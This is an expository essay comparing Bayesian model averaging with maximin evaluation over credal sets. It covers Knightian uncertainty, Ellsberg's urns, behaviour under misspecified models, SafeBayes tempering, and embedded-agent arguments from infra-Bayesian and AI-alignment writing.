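# Averaging over models or guarding against the worst: Bayesian and maximin evaluation of policies with credal sets

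## Policies, models and sets of models

Bayesian averaging and maximin are two ways of evaluating a policy when nobody knows which model of the world is right. Bayesian averaging gives each candidate model a weight and takes the weighted average of the policy's expected results under the models. Maximin uses no weights. It ranks policies by their lowest expected result under any model in a set, so the best policy is the one whose lowest result is highest. The two methods can lead to opposite choices from the same information. They also rest on different assumptions about how the truth relates to the models considered.

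### What a policy and a model produce together

A policy is a complete plan that specifies what to do after every possible history of observations. For example, a doctor's policy might be to start a patient on drug A, continue it if the patient recovers within a week, and otherwise switch to drug B. Starting with drug A is only the first step of this policy.

A model of the environment gives, for each history and each action, the probabilities of what the agent will observe next. A policy and a model together determine a probability distribution over whole histories. Suppose that under some model drug A works within a week for 60% of patients, and drug B works for half of the patients for whom A fails. The doctor's policy then leads to early recovery with probability 0.6, late recovery with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and no recovery with probability 0.2. Under the same model, a policy that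 starts with drug B would produce a different distribution.

Utility is a number for how good a history is. If early recovery has utility 10, late recovery 6 and no recovery 0, the policy's expected utility under this model is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2. In general

V(π, μ) = Σ μ^π(h) · U(h),

where π is the policy, μ the model, μ^π the distribution over histories h that the two produce together, and U the utility. With several models and a weight w(μ) on each, the weights summing to 1, the policy's Bayesian value is the average Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ). The weights are a prior before any evidence comes in and a posterior afterwards. Statisticians often work with losses, which they want small, in place of utilities. That only reverses the signs, and maximin becomes minimax.

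### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and the credal set

The doctor above does not know what will happen to the patient but does know the odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight called this measurable kind of uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which later writers call Knightian uncertainty or ambiguity. He thought uncertainty is usually unmeasurable because the situation is too unusual for anyone to collect and count similar cases. Knight did not draw a cautious decision rule from the distinction. For a single isolated case he saw "no difference for conduct" between the two, since people form an estimate and treat it like any other probability, though he added reservations. The claim that someone facing Knightian uncertainty should guard against the worst therefore needs a separate argument.

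An urn example shows how to represent such uncertainty. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red and black, and we know only that at most 25 are red. A Bayesian would choose a prior over the number of red balls. If the prior is uniform from 0 to 25, the probability that the next ball is red is 1/8. Someone who sees no grounds for this prior, or any other, can say only that the probability of red lies in the interval [0, 1/4]. Each point in the interval corresponds to a probability distribution over red and black. The whole interval represents a credal set, which is a closed, convex set of distributions that are all considered possible and have no weights attached. A wide interval therefore differs from a precise probability held with little confidence, because a Bayesian can still use the precise probability to decide how to bet.

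Every bet on the urn now has a range of expected values. A ticket that pays 6 on red and costs 1 on black has expected value 7r − 1 when the probability of red is r, which ranges from −1 to 0.75 over the set. The bottom of the range is the ticket's worst-case value, also called its lower expectation. The minimum is taken over distributions, and the agent still averages over outcomes within each one, so maximin with a credal set is much less pessimistic than preparing for the worst possible outcome. If the set contains a single distribution, the worst-case value is the ordinary expected value.

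Intervals like this also arise from ordinary data. Quaeghebeur's summer school lectures, *Imprecise probability foundations* (2026), use a sample of eight people, three with blood group A, two with B, one with AB and two with O. One treatment has effectiveness 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1 for these four groups, and another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8. If the sample frequencies are taken as probabilities, the second treatment has slightly higher expected effectiveness, 0.4625 against 0.45. Suppose the blood test is replaced with a cheaper one that does not distinguish A from B. Five of the eight people are then known only to be A or B, in an unknown split. Over all possible splits, the expected effectiveness of each treatment ranges from 0.425 to 0.4875. The first treatment does worst if all five people are A, and the second does worst if all five are B. Which model in the set is worst therefore depends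 on the policy being evaluated, so there need not be a single worst model that an agent could identify in advance and plan against.

### Why closed and convex

The urn allows only 26 distributions, one for each number of red balls from 0 to 25, and the interval fills in the gaps between them. One reason to fill them in is that somebody may have tossed a coin to choose between an urn with no red balls and an urn with 25. The chance of red would then be 12.5%, which no single urn of 100 balls can give. An agent who thinks both urns are possible, and has no view on how the urn was chosen, has little reason to exclude this mixture. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

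Adding mixtures to the set never changes a policy's worst-case value, so it does not affect maximin. The expected value under a mixture is the average of the expected values under its ingredients, and an average cannot fall below the lowest of them. In a convex set, the minimum always occurs at a corner (an extreme point, one that is not a mixture of other members), so only the corners need checking. For the urn, these are 0 and 1/4.

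A closed set includes its boundary, so with finitely many outcomes some member gives the minimum expected value. Suppose instead that the probabilities of red in the set ran from 0 to 1/4 but excluded 0. A ticket that pays 1 on red would then have expected values arbitrarily close to 0, but no member would give exactly 0, so there would be no worst member.

Making a set of distributions convex can add distributions that lack a property all the original ones share. Suppose a coin lands heads either 10% of the time or 90% of the time, with independent tosses in both cases. The even mixture of the two gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each toss but two heads in a row a probability of 0.41, where independence would require 0.25. This does not affect a worst-case value, for the reason just given, but it can affect other decision rules. Usage in the field is accordingly looser than the definition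 above. Quaeghebeur, for example, counts any non-empty set of distributions as a credal set and describes the closed, convex ones as "computationally convenient".

### Where the ideas come from

The statistician Abraham Wald brought the two evaluations together. In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947), he defined the Bayes solution of a decision problem as the procedure that minimises expected risk under a given prior. (Wald's "risk" is an expected loss, unrelated to Knight's use of the word.) According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, he had already proposed minimising the maximum risk in his first paper on the subject, though historians disagree about how much John von Neumann's 1928 work on games influenced him there. His book, *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), treats Bayes and minimax solutions together and interprets the decision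 problem as a zero-sum game between two players.

The use of sets of probabilities to describe belief has a separate, older history. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and the statistician I. J. Good held that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval. The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended such sets from *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) onwards. Bas van Fraassen calls the same object a "representor". People usually read Good as saying that a person has a precise probability which introspection cannot quite reach. Levi, by contrast, thought that a person may see clearly that the evidence supports no single number, so that naming one would be "unwarranted and arbitrary", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him. He also wanted the sets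 to be convex, on the ground that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any weighted average of them as a way of settling the conflict. The same appendix finds his case for this unclear and raises the trouble with independence as a further puzzle.

The statistician Peter Walley collected the mathematics in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* in 1991, and "imprecise probability" has been the usual umbrella term since. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that the term now covers both Good's case and Levi's. The difference matters for the choice of rule because in Good's case, where a precise probability exists but is hard to reach, maximin is at best a stopgap until someone elicits it. That objection doesn't apply in Levi's case, where the evidence supports no precise probability.

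### A bold policy and a cautious one

The smallest example in which the two evaluations rank policies differently has two models and two policies. Each entry is the expected utility of a policy under one model, so it already averages over any randomness within that model. Model 1 has weight 1 − w and model 2 has weight w.

| Policy | Under model 1 | Under model 2 | Bayesian value | Worst-case value |
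| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold | 10 | −20 | 10 − 30w | −20 |
| Cautious | 4 | 3 | 4 − w | 3 |

The two policies have equal Bayesian values when 10 − 30w = 4 − w, which gives w = 6/29, or about 0.21. Averaging favors the bold policy below that weight and the cautious policy above it. At w = 0.1, the bold policy has a value of 7 and the cautious policy 3.9. At w = 0.3, the values are 1 and 3.7.

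Maximin compares −20 with 3 and picks the cautious policy whatever w is. An agent who thinks model 2 has one chance in a thousand makes the same choice as an agent who is nearly sure of it, provided both keep model 2 in the set. Critics regard this as maximin's main defect. A defender would reply that the agent needs some basis for the weight of one in a thousand, and that if the agent made it up, the average depends on an invented number.

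Maximin's choice still depends on the weights, because they set the limits of the credal set. Suppose the agent has reason to believe that w is at most 0.1 but no reason to be more precise. The credal set then contains only the mixtures with w between 0 and 0.1. Over that smaller set, the bold policy's worst-case value is 7 and the cautious policy's is 3.9, so maximin picks the bold one.

### When the truth is not on the list

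Both columns of values in the table depend on assumptions about the real environment. The bold policy earns its Bayesian value of 7 on average if one of the two models is true and 0.1 is the right weight. The cautious policy has a guaranteed value of at least 3 if the truth is model 1, model 2 or a mixture of them. If the real environment is instead a third one, in which the bold policy yields −5 and the cautious policy −8, the guarantee fails and the policy that maximin selects for safety does worse than the other.

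Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's models. When it fails, the models are misspecified. Wald built the assumption into his framework, in which the unknown distribution is "merely known to be an element of a given class", and he took the class as part of the statement of the problem. In one of his examples, an inspector has to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods after testing a random sample, and the only unknown is the proportion of defective units. The assumption is mild in that case, but it is much harder to defend for an agent acting in the physical world. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of learning with credal sets called infra-Bayesianism, connected the failure of realizability to such an agent being part of the environment it is trying to model. An exact model of that environment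 would have to include the agent.

A credal set must still be assumed to contain the true process, but this assumption can be far easier to satisfy than it is for a list of models. Consider the set of all distributions over infinite coin-toss sequences in which every even-numbered toss lands heads. If the even-numbered tosses do land heads, the set contains the true process, even when the other tosses follow a pattern too complicated for anyone to write down. A Bayesian who wants the true process among the models must model the other tosses too.

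If the truth lies outside the set of models, it matters how far outside, and there are two common ways to measure this. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If P gives three outcomes the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and Q gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the largest difference is on the third outcome, so the distance is 0.2. With finitely many outcomes, the distance equals half the sum of the absolute differences, here half of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome.

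Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse forecasts are expected to be when they use the wrong distribution. A forecaster's log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The KL divergence from P to Q is the extra log loss expected from forecasting with Q when P is true, Σ P(x) · ln(P(x)/Q(x)). If a coin is fair and the forecaster gives heads 1/4 and tails 3/4, the divergence is 0.5 × ln 2 + 0.5 × ln(2/3), or about 0.144. If instead the coin lands heads a quarter of the time and the forecaster thinks it is fair, the divergence is about 0.131. KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense because it is not symmetric.

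The two measures can give very different results. If one ball in the urn of 100 is red and a model includes no red balls, the total variation distance is 0.01, but the KL divergence from the truth to the model is infinite because the model assigns probability zero to something that can happen. This error makes almost no difference to someone betting a modest sum on a single draw, but an agent who updates by Bayes' rule will permanently discard the model the first time a red ball appears. So we have to specify the distance and how the agent will use the model before we can say what an average or worst-case evaluation guarantees when the true environment is not among the models.

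## Averaging over models, and what happens when none of them is true

A Bayesian agent updates the weights on its models as observations come in, and picks the policy with the highest average value under the updated weights. Suppose that a warning light may come on before the agent has to choose between the bold and cautious policies of the last section. The light comes on with probability 0.1 under model 1 and 0.6 under model 2, and model 2 starts with weight 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability of the observation under that model, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. If the light comes on, model 1 gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and model 2 gets 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so model 2's new weight is 0.06/0.15 = 0.4. The bold policy is then worth −2 and the cautious one 3.6. If the light stays off, model 2's weight drops to about 0.05 and the bold policy is worth about 8.6.

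The agent could instead have chosen a plan before seeing whether the light came on. The plan "bold unless the light comes on" has an expected utility of 9.4 under model 1 and −6.2 under model 2, which average to 7.84 with the prior weights. Always being bold has an expected utility of only 7. Updating first and then choosing leads to the same plan. The two procedures always agree for a Bayesian, but they may disagree for an agent with a credal set.

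### One mixture in place of many models

Expectation is linear, so it makes no difference whether the agent averages over histories first or over models first:

Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ) = Σ M^π(h) · U(h), where M^π(h) = Σ w(μ) · μ^π(h).

The left side is the Bayesian value of the policy π, and the right side is its expected utility under a single model, the mixture M. An agent with a thousand weighted models therefore ranks policies the same way as an agent who is certain of M.

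M can behave quite differently from the models it averages. In the last section's even mixture of a 10% coin and a 90% coin, each coin's flips are independent, but under M one head raises the chance of another from 0.5 to 0.82, because a head is evidence for the 90% coin.

### The case for averaging

The best-known argument comes from Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage laid down axioms for an agent's preferences among acts, where an act fixes a consequence for each possible state of the world. One axiom requires the ranking of acts to be transitive and complete, so that the agent can compare any two. Under another, the sure-thing principle, if two acts give the same result when some event happens, that shared result should not affect which act the agent prefers. Without assuming that the agent has probabilities, Savage used these and a few further axioms to prove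 that the agent must rank acts by expected utility under a single probability distribution, which the preferences determine uniquely.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable to the agent but together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone regards 0.6 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell them both tickets for a total of 1.2, pay out 1 whatever the weather, and keep 0.2. This can't happen to someone whose prices obey the laws of probability.

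Wald's argument relies on admissibility rather than on preferences or bets. A policy is admissible if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible policy maximizes expected utility averaged over the models with some prior, or is a limit of such policies. With two models, we can plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the two models. Randomizing between policies fills in the region between the points. An admissible policy lies on the upper-right edge of this region. Some straight line touches the region there, and its slope gives the prior weights for which the policy is best.

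This result supports averaging less strongly than people sometimes think. The cautious policy is admissible and is the Bayesian choice for any weight on model 2 above 6/29, so an agent who picked it by maximin also passes Wald's test. (Statisticians call the prior that matches a maximin choice "least favourable".) By the theorem, the agent should act as some Bayesian would, but the theorem doesn't determine which prior to use, and it applies only to comparisons of policies under the models on the list.

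### Which premise the defender of credal sets rejects

The usual counterexample to Savage comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds black and white balls in equal numbers, and another holds them in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows why no Bayesian can share this preference. The chances of black and of white would both have to be higher in the known urn, but each urn's two chances must sum to 1.

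The preference breaks the sure-thing principle. A bet on black from the known urn and a bet on black from the unknown urn pay the same whenever the two drawn balls match, so only draws with different colours should affect the choice. In those draws, a bet on black from one urn pays the same as a bet on white from the other. Anyone who prefers the known urn when betting on black should therefore prefer the unknown urn when betting on white, but the people Ellsberg described prefer the known urn for both colours.

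A maximin agent whose credal set puts the chance of black in the unknown urn between 0.3 and 0.7 values either bet on that urn at 0.3 and either bet on the known urn at 0.5, and so has Ellsberg's preferences. In Hill's account, maximin weakens the sure-thing principle and keeps the complete ranking. Under a different rule for credal sets, an agent prefers one act to another only when it is better under every probability in the set. This rule keeps the sure-thing principle and gives up completeness. A defender of credal sets therefore has to say which axiom to relax. Hill describes the consequences, especially for sequences of choices, as the main point of dispute between Bayesians and their critics.

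The Dutch-book argument also assumes something one can reject, that an agent has a single price at which it would either buy or sell a ticket. With the first section's urn, in which the chance of red is between 0 and 1/4, a cautious agent would pay nothing for a ticket worth 1 on red, would ask at least 0.25 to sell one, and would not trade at prices in between. Nobody can use those two prices to guarantee the agent a loss, although the agent turns down trades that a Bayesian with a well-founded prior would accept.

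### What averaging guarantees when every model is wrong

None of these arguments says how well a Bayesian will do in an environment that is not among its models. The mixture itself comes with a guarantee about that, and the proof is short. Let P be the true distribution over whole sequences of observations and let Q be any one of the models, with prior weight w. The mixture M contains w · Q as one of its terms and the other terms cannot be negative, so M(x) ≥ w · Q(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms, the total log loss from forecasting with M exceeds the total from forecasting with Q by at most ln(1/w), whatever happens. Averaging over the sequences that P generates gives

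KL(P‖M) ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/w).

Both divergences here cover the whole sequence, while the last term is a constant that doesn't depend on the sequence's length. For a model with a prior weight of one in a thousand, this term is ln 1000, or about 6.9, whether the sequence has a hundred observations or a million. If Q is true, the total excess loss never exceeds about 6.9, so the average excess per observation must shrink towards zero. If Q's divergence from the truth is 0.05 per observation, M's is at most 0.05 plus 6.9 divided by the number of observations, and this second term becomes negligible as the sequence grows.

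The proof does not assume that P is among the models. Andrew Barron published a more general bound of this kind in 1998, and Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, point out that his proof still works if the models are completely wrong. When models have continuous parameters, no single parameter value has positive weight, and the extra loss from averaging grows slowly with the number of observations n, typically as half the number of parameters times ln n. For a regression with six parameters, that is about 14 after 100 observations and 28 after 10,000, plus or minus a constant.

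So a Bayesian average predicts about as well as the member nearest the truth. This guarantee holds even when realizability fails, though critics of averaging sometimes say that a Bayesian then has none. But the bound is useful only if some member is close to the truth in log loss. When the agent acts, the bound also covers only forecasts along the policy the agent follows, so beliefs about what other policies would have led to can stay wrong indefinitely.

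### Convergence to the nearest model

The same logarithms determine which model the posterior favours as data accumulate. Suppose the observations are independent draws from P. After n of them, the log posterior odds of model A against model B are the log prior odds plus a sum of n terms ln(A(x)/B(x)). Each term has expected value KL(P‖B) − KL(P‖A), where the divergences are now per observation. If KL(P‖A) is the smaller divergence, the sum grows in proportion to n and the odds in favour of A grow exponentially.

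Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved the general theorem that, under certain conditions, the posterior eventually concentrates on a set of models. For independent observations, these are the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Berk also found that the set can have several members, in which case the posterior need not converge. If the model is correct, the posterior converges to the one true value.

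In an example from Grünwald and van Ommen, one model gives a coin a 20% chance of landing heads and another gives it an 80% chance. The coin is actually fair, so both models are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds of the 80% model by 4, and each tail divides them by 4, so an excess of six heads or six tails gives odds of 4,096 to 1 in favor of one model. After 400 tosses, the excess is at least that large about four times in five. The Bayesian will therefore usually be almost certain of one of the two models, and chance determines which.

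The conditions in Berk's theorem become more demanding when the class of models is large. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior still concentrates around the nearest model in infinite-dimensional classes. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) simplifies those proofs and gives examples in which the posterior fails to concentrate around the nearest model even though the prior puts positive weight on every KL-neighbourhood of it. Convex classes are easier to handle because no mixture of their members can behave very differently from every individual member.

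### When the nearest model is the wrong one for the decision

Convergence to the nearest model is of little use if the agent needs the model for something that has little effect on log loss. Suppose that in each round a catastrophe happens with probability 0.01 and, independently, an ordinary bit comes up 1 with probability 0.7. The agent has two models, one wrong about the catastrophe and the other wrong about the bit. Each round it can take a bet that pays 1 and loses 1,000 if there is a catastrophe.

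| | Chance of catastrophe | Chance that the bit is 1 | KL divergence from the truth, per round | Value of the bet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0 | −9 |
| Model A | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.036 | +0.9 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.082 | −9 |

The divergence of A comes entirely from the catastrophe: 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.036. The divergence of B comes entirely from the bit: 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082. Model A has the smaller divergence, so the posterior concentrates on it. If the models start with equal weights, the agent expects to profit from the bet once the odds of A pass 10 to 1, which takes about 50 rounds at the average rate. It then comes to expect a gain of nearly 0.9 per round, but loses 9 per round on average.

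The agent updates on the catastrophes as well as the bits. Each catastrophe multiplies the odds of model B by 100, and one happens about every 100 rounds, but over 100 rounds the bits typically multiply the odds of A by more than 3,000. Bayes' rule combines the plentiful evidence about the bit with the scarce evidence about the catastrophe without regard to the stakes. Total variation distance would rank the models the same way, since A's probability for any event in a single round is off by at most 0.0099, while B's can be off by 0.2. Multiplied by a loss of 1,000, A's error of 0.0099 accounts for the whole difference between +0.9 and −9.

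An agent's own actions can make this worse. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect the data they see. The nearest model then depends on how often the learner takes each action, and its behaviour may never settle. This happens in our example if we change it so that the agent observes catastrophes only when it bets and bits only when it doesn't. Betting produces evidence that favours B, so the agent eventually stops, and abstaining then produces evidence that favours A, so it eventually starts again. The two drifts balance when the agent bets in about 69% of rounds, and it loses an average of 9 per bet.

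Even a model that is very close to the truth in total variation may lead to wrong conclusions after updating. *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013) reports that for any Bayesian model with finitely many parameters, there is another model, arbitrarily close in total variation distance, that leads to the opposite conclusion however much data there is. As a toy example, suppose we start with a prior over coin-tossing models and give a weight of 0.001 to one extra model, which predicts with certainty the exact sequence of 100 tosses that somebody has just recorded. The forecasts of the original and modified priors differ by at most 0.001 on any event. But after updating on the 100 tosses, nearly all the posterior weight is on the extra model, whose forecast for the next toss can be anything. The modified prior is contrived, and a typical nearby prior would do far less damage.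 So the result mostly shows that closeness before updating does not by itself guarantee closeness afterwards.

### A failure in ordinary regression

The catastrophe example has only two models and an extreme bet. Grünwald and van Ommen looked for problems with one of the most common statistical methods, linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. They gave a Bayesian 51 models, using between 0 and 50 inputs, with standard priors. All the models assume the noise has the same variance everywhere.

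In the simulated data, only the first four inputs mattered, each with a coefficient of 0.1. Each data point was equally likely to be informative or "easy". At an easy point, every input and the outcome were zero. The informative points had twice the noise variance of a comparison experiment in which the models were correct, so the average noise variance was the same in both experiments. The models were wrong about the noise, but one of them contained the true relationship between inputs and outcome. That model was closest to the true distribution in KL divergence and also gave the smallest squared error.

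When the models were correct, standard Bayesian averaging performed excellently. With the easy points added, the posterior moved to models with far too many inputs, and the squared error over the first 100 data points was about three times that of the best model. Bayesian averaging also underestimated its own errors. It eventually recovered, but took much longer when the class included models with up to 100 inputs. The authors suspect that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs, though they did not prove this for regression.

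The mixture bound held throughout. The mixture had lower log loss than the best single model, which is possible because a mixture of models need not resemble any of them. It forecast the easy points with very small variance, and the improvement in log loss there outweighed the loss from getting the relationship wrong everywhere else. In the version they published in 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect "hypercompression" and identify it as the cause of the failure. By about the 90th data point in one run, the mixture was ahead by a margin that had a probability below e⁻³⁰, less than one in ten trillion, under the model and prior together.

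According to the paper, the setup was "evilly chosen" and nobody knows how often real data behave this way. The experiment is still worrying because the error in the models looks harmless. There were no outliers, and the model class contained a good predictor. Common non-Bayesian ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems on the same data.

### How a Bayesian can reply

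The simplest response is to use more models. In the catastrophe example, the agent has two opinions about the catastrophe and two about the bit, but considers only two of the four combinations. If it adds the other two, one of them is true, and the posterior concentrates on it. The penalty for adding models in the mixture bound is small. With equal weights, it rises from ln 2 to ln 4, and even for a million models it is only about 14. The agent usually runs out of computation long before this penalty matters.

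But a larger class doesn't always help. In the regression experiment, adding models that were wrong in the same way made the failure last longer. Grünwald and van Ommen note that a convex class would solve the problem, but it would have to include every mixture of bell curves as a possible noise distribution, which they consider impractical.

Hierarchical priors put a prior on the prior weights themselves. By the linearity argument above, averaging over possible weights just gives another set of weights on the same models. An agent unsure how to weight A and B still ends up with A. The hierarchy helps when its upper level adds new models, for example by making the catastrophe rate a free parameter that the agent learns separately from the bit. In the regression experiments, most of the alternative priors did not help. One from the literature worked well until the share of easy points increased.

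Tempered updating keeps the models but learns from the data more slowly. The agent raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Ordinary updating has η = 1, and an agent with η = 0 never learns. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with SafeBayes. For each candidate η, this procedure goes through the data in order and adds up the expected log loss from forecasting the next point with one model drawn at random from the posterior, instead of with the whole mixture. It then picks the η with the smallest total. This removes the reward for hypercompression, since a forecast from a single model gains nothing from mixing. In the main experiment, SafeBayes usually chose an η near 0.4 and did nearly as well as the easy points allowed, needing about twice as much data as with correct models. The obvious Bayesian alternative, picking the η that makes the data most probable,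 failed.

Tempering would not stop the agent from accepting the ruinous bet, because the log odds of A would still grow by 0.046η per round. At η = 0.4 the agent would accept after about 125 rounds instead of 50. In the *Supplementary material* to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot handle every kind of misspecification. It is meant for tasks where the KL-nearest model also performs well, such as squared-error prediction in linear regression. For other tasks they suggest replacing the likelihood with one based on the loss that matters. Applied to the bet, this would weight each model by the results of the choice that is best under it. Betting is the best choice under model A, but it loses 9 per round on average, so the weight would move to B. The weights would then be good for this bet and perhaps for nothing else, whereas one of the attractions of Bayesian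 inference is that a single posterior can be used with every utility function.

A Bayesian statistician would probably say that the agent should check its favoured model against its data. After 1,000 rounds it has seen about ten catastrophes, but under model A it should expect one in 10,000 rounds. Any such check would reveal the mismatch, and Grünwald and van Ommen, like many Bayesians, regard these checks as part of good practice. I think this is the best of the replies for a scientist analysing data, who can then build a better model.

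It is less helpful to an agent that has to act while the evidence accumulates, because the agent may suffer the ten catastrophes before it has enough evidence.

### An agent inside its environment

All these replies rely on getting some model close enough to the truth. Gelb (2025) argues in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that an agent acting in the real world can't count on having the true one. Gelb starts from Kosoy's point that an exact model would have to include the agent, and adds that such a model would be more complex than anything the agent can compute. Gelb calls this limit irreflexivity. It applies to agents that modify themselves, since they need a model of themselves to do so, and to agents that model one another. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself.

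A reader of the essay objected that hypotheses can be too hard to compute and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of its largest group of mutually connected points or the size of its largest group of points with no connections between them. Both are very hard to calculate for large networks. But a learner who may choose the network can submit one in which every point is connected to every other, and the output will show which function it is. Someone replying in the same discussion accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and thought it implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

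That seems right, but the argument rules out only an exactly correct model, and the mixture bound requires only an approximately correct one. Two of Gelb's examples show how much this difference matters. An agent believes that a coin has some fixed bias, considers all biases equally likely, and predicts heads with probability (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2). If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, the forecast settles at 1/2, which matches the overall frequency but misses the pattern. If the coin gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, the forecast never settles. After the four heads, it gives heads a probability of 2/3, and the next eight tosses are all tails. After those, it gives tails a probability of about 0.65, and the next sixteen tosses are all heads.

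In Gelb's main example, an opponent exploits the missing model. Omega can ask Bob one of two yes-or-no questions, and Bob thinks each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. He can refuse to bet, or he can bet on the answer, winning 1.10 if he is right and losing 1 if he is wrong. By his estimate, the bet has an expected payoff of 0.05. But Omega can predict both the true answers and Bob's, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would get both right a quarter of the time, so his real expected payoff is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475.

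Gelb calls this a Dutch book against Bob, though strictly Bob can win a single round and is only nearly certain to lose over many. Bob could also escape it as a Bayesian, by including a model in which the choice of question depends on how he is going to answer. Gelb considers that an odd causal structure to have to believe, but it can be written down, and a Bayesian who merely tracked how often his bets won would soon stop betting. The example shows that Bob has to think of the right model beforehand.

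Ingrid, the other player in the example, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she gives, some member of the set is one in which Omega picks the question she gets wrong. Betting therefore has a negative worst-case value, while refusing has a value of zero, so she refuses. She would also refuse if Omega chose the questions by tossing a coin, and would then give up an expected gain of 0.05 in every round.

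## Taking the worst case over a credal set

Ingrid refuses Omega's bet because she follows maximin. With C for her credal set, she chooses the policy that attains

max over π of [ min over μ in C of V(π, μ) ].

She finds the inner minimum separately for each policy, since the worst member can differ between policies, as it did for Quaeghebeur's two treatments.

### Finding the worst member

A policy's value under a mixture of models is never lower than its lowest value under the models being mixed. The agent therefore needs to check only the extreme points of a credal set, even though the set usually has infinitely many members. For the same reason, taking the convex hull of a set (adding all mixtures of its members) doesn't change any policy's worst-case value.

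The doctor in the earlier example assigns utility 10 to early recovery, 6 to late recovery and 0 to failure. If the doctor knows only that a policy leads to early recovery with probability at least 0.4, and that failure is no more likely than late recovery, the possible distributions form a triangle. Its corners give early recovery, late recovery and failure the probabilities (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The policy's expected utility at these corners is 10, 7.6 and 5.8, so its worst-case value is 5.8.

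This is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. Writing e, l and n for the three probabilities, the doctor minimises 10e + 6l subject to e + l + n = 1, e ≥ 0.4, n ≤ l and no negative probabilities. Listing the corners works here but soon becomes impractical. If twenty outcomes each have a probability of at most 0.1, every corner gives 0.1 to ten of them and nothing to the rest, so there are 184,756 corners. Standard algorithms find the minimum without visiting them all, and they also produce a short proof that it is correct. For the doctor, the proof is the identity

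10e + 6l = 3(e + l + n) + 7e + 3(l − n).

The first bracket equals 1, e is at least 0.4, and the last bracket cannot be negative, so the total is at least 3 + 2.8 = 5.8.

Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that the worst-case values of all possible payoffs completely determine a credal set. A list of probability intervals for each event may not be enough to determine it. Consider the set of distributions on the straight line from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The intervals for the three outcomes are [0.2, 0.4], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.2, 0.5], and they also allow (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is not on the line. A ticket that pays 1 on the first outcome and loses 2 on the second has an expected value of −0.4 everywhere on the line but −0.6 under the extra distribution. An agent that stores only the intervals will therefore be more cautious than its information requires.

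### The three-colour urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg asked people to imagine a second kind of urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The credal set consists of the distributions (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) over red, black and yellow, where λ, the probability of black, can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so if we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0, a bet's expected utility is its probability of winning.

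| Bet wins on | Chance of winning | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | λ | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − λ | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Ellsberg offered the first two bets as one choice and the last two as another. Very often, people preferred to bet on red rather than black, and on black or yellow rather than red or yellow. No single probability distribution is consistent with both preferences. Preferring red to black requires red to be more likely than black. But yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring black or yellow to red or yellow requires black to be more likely than red.

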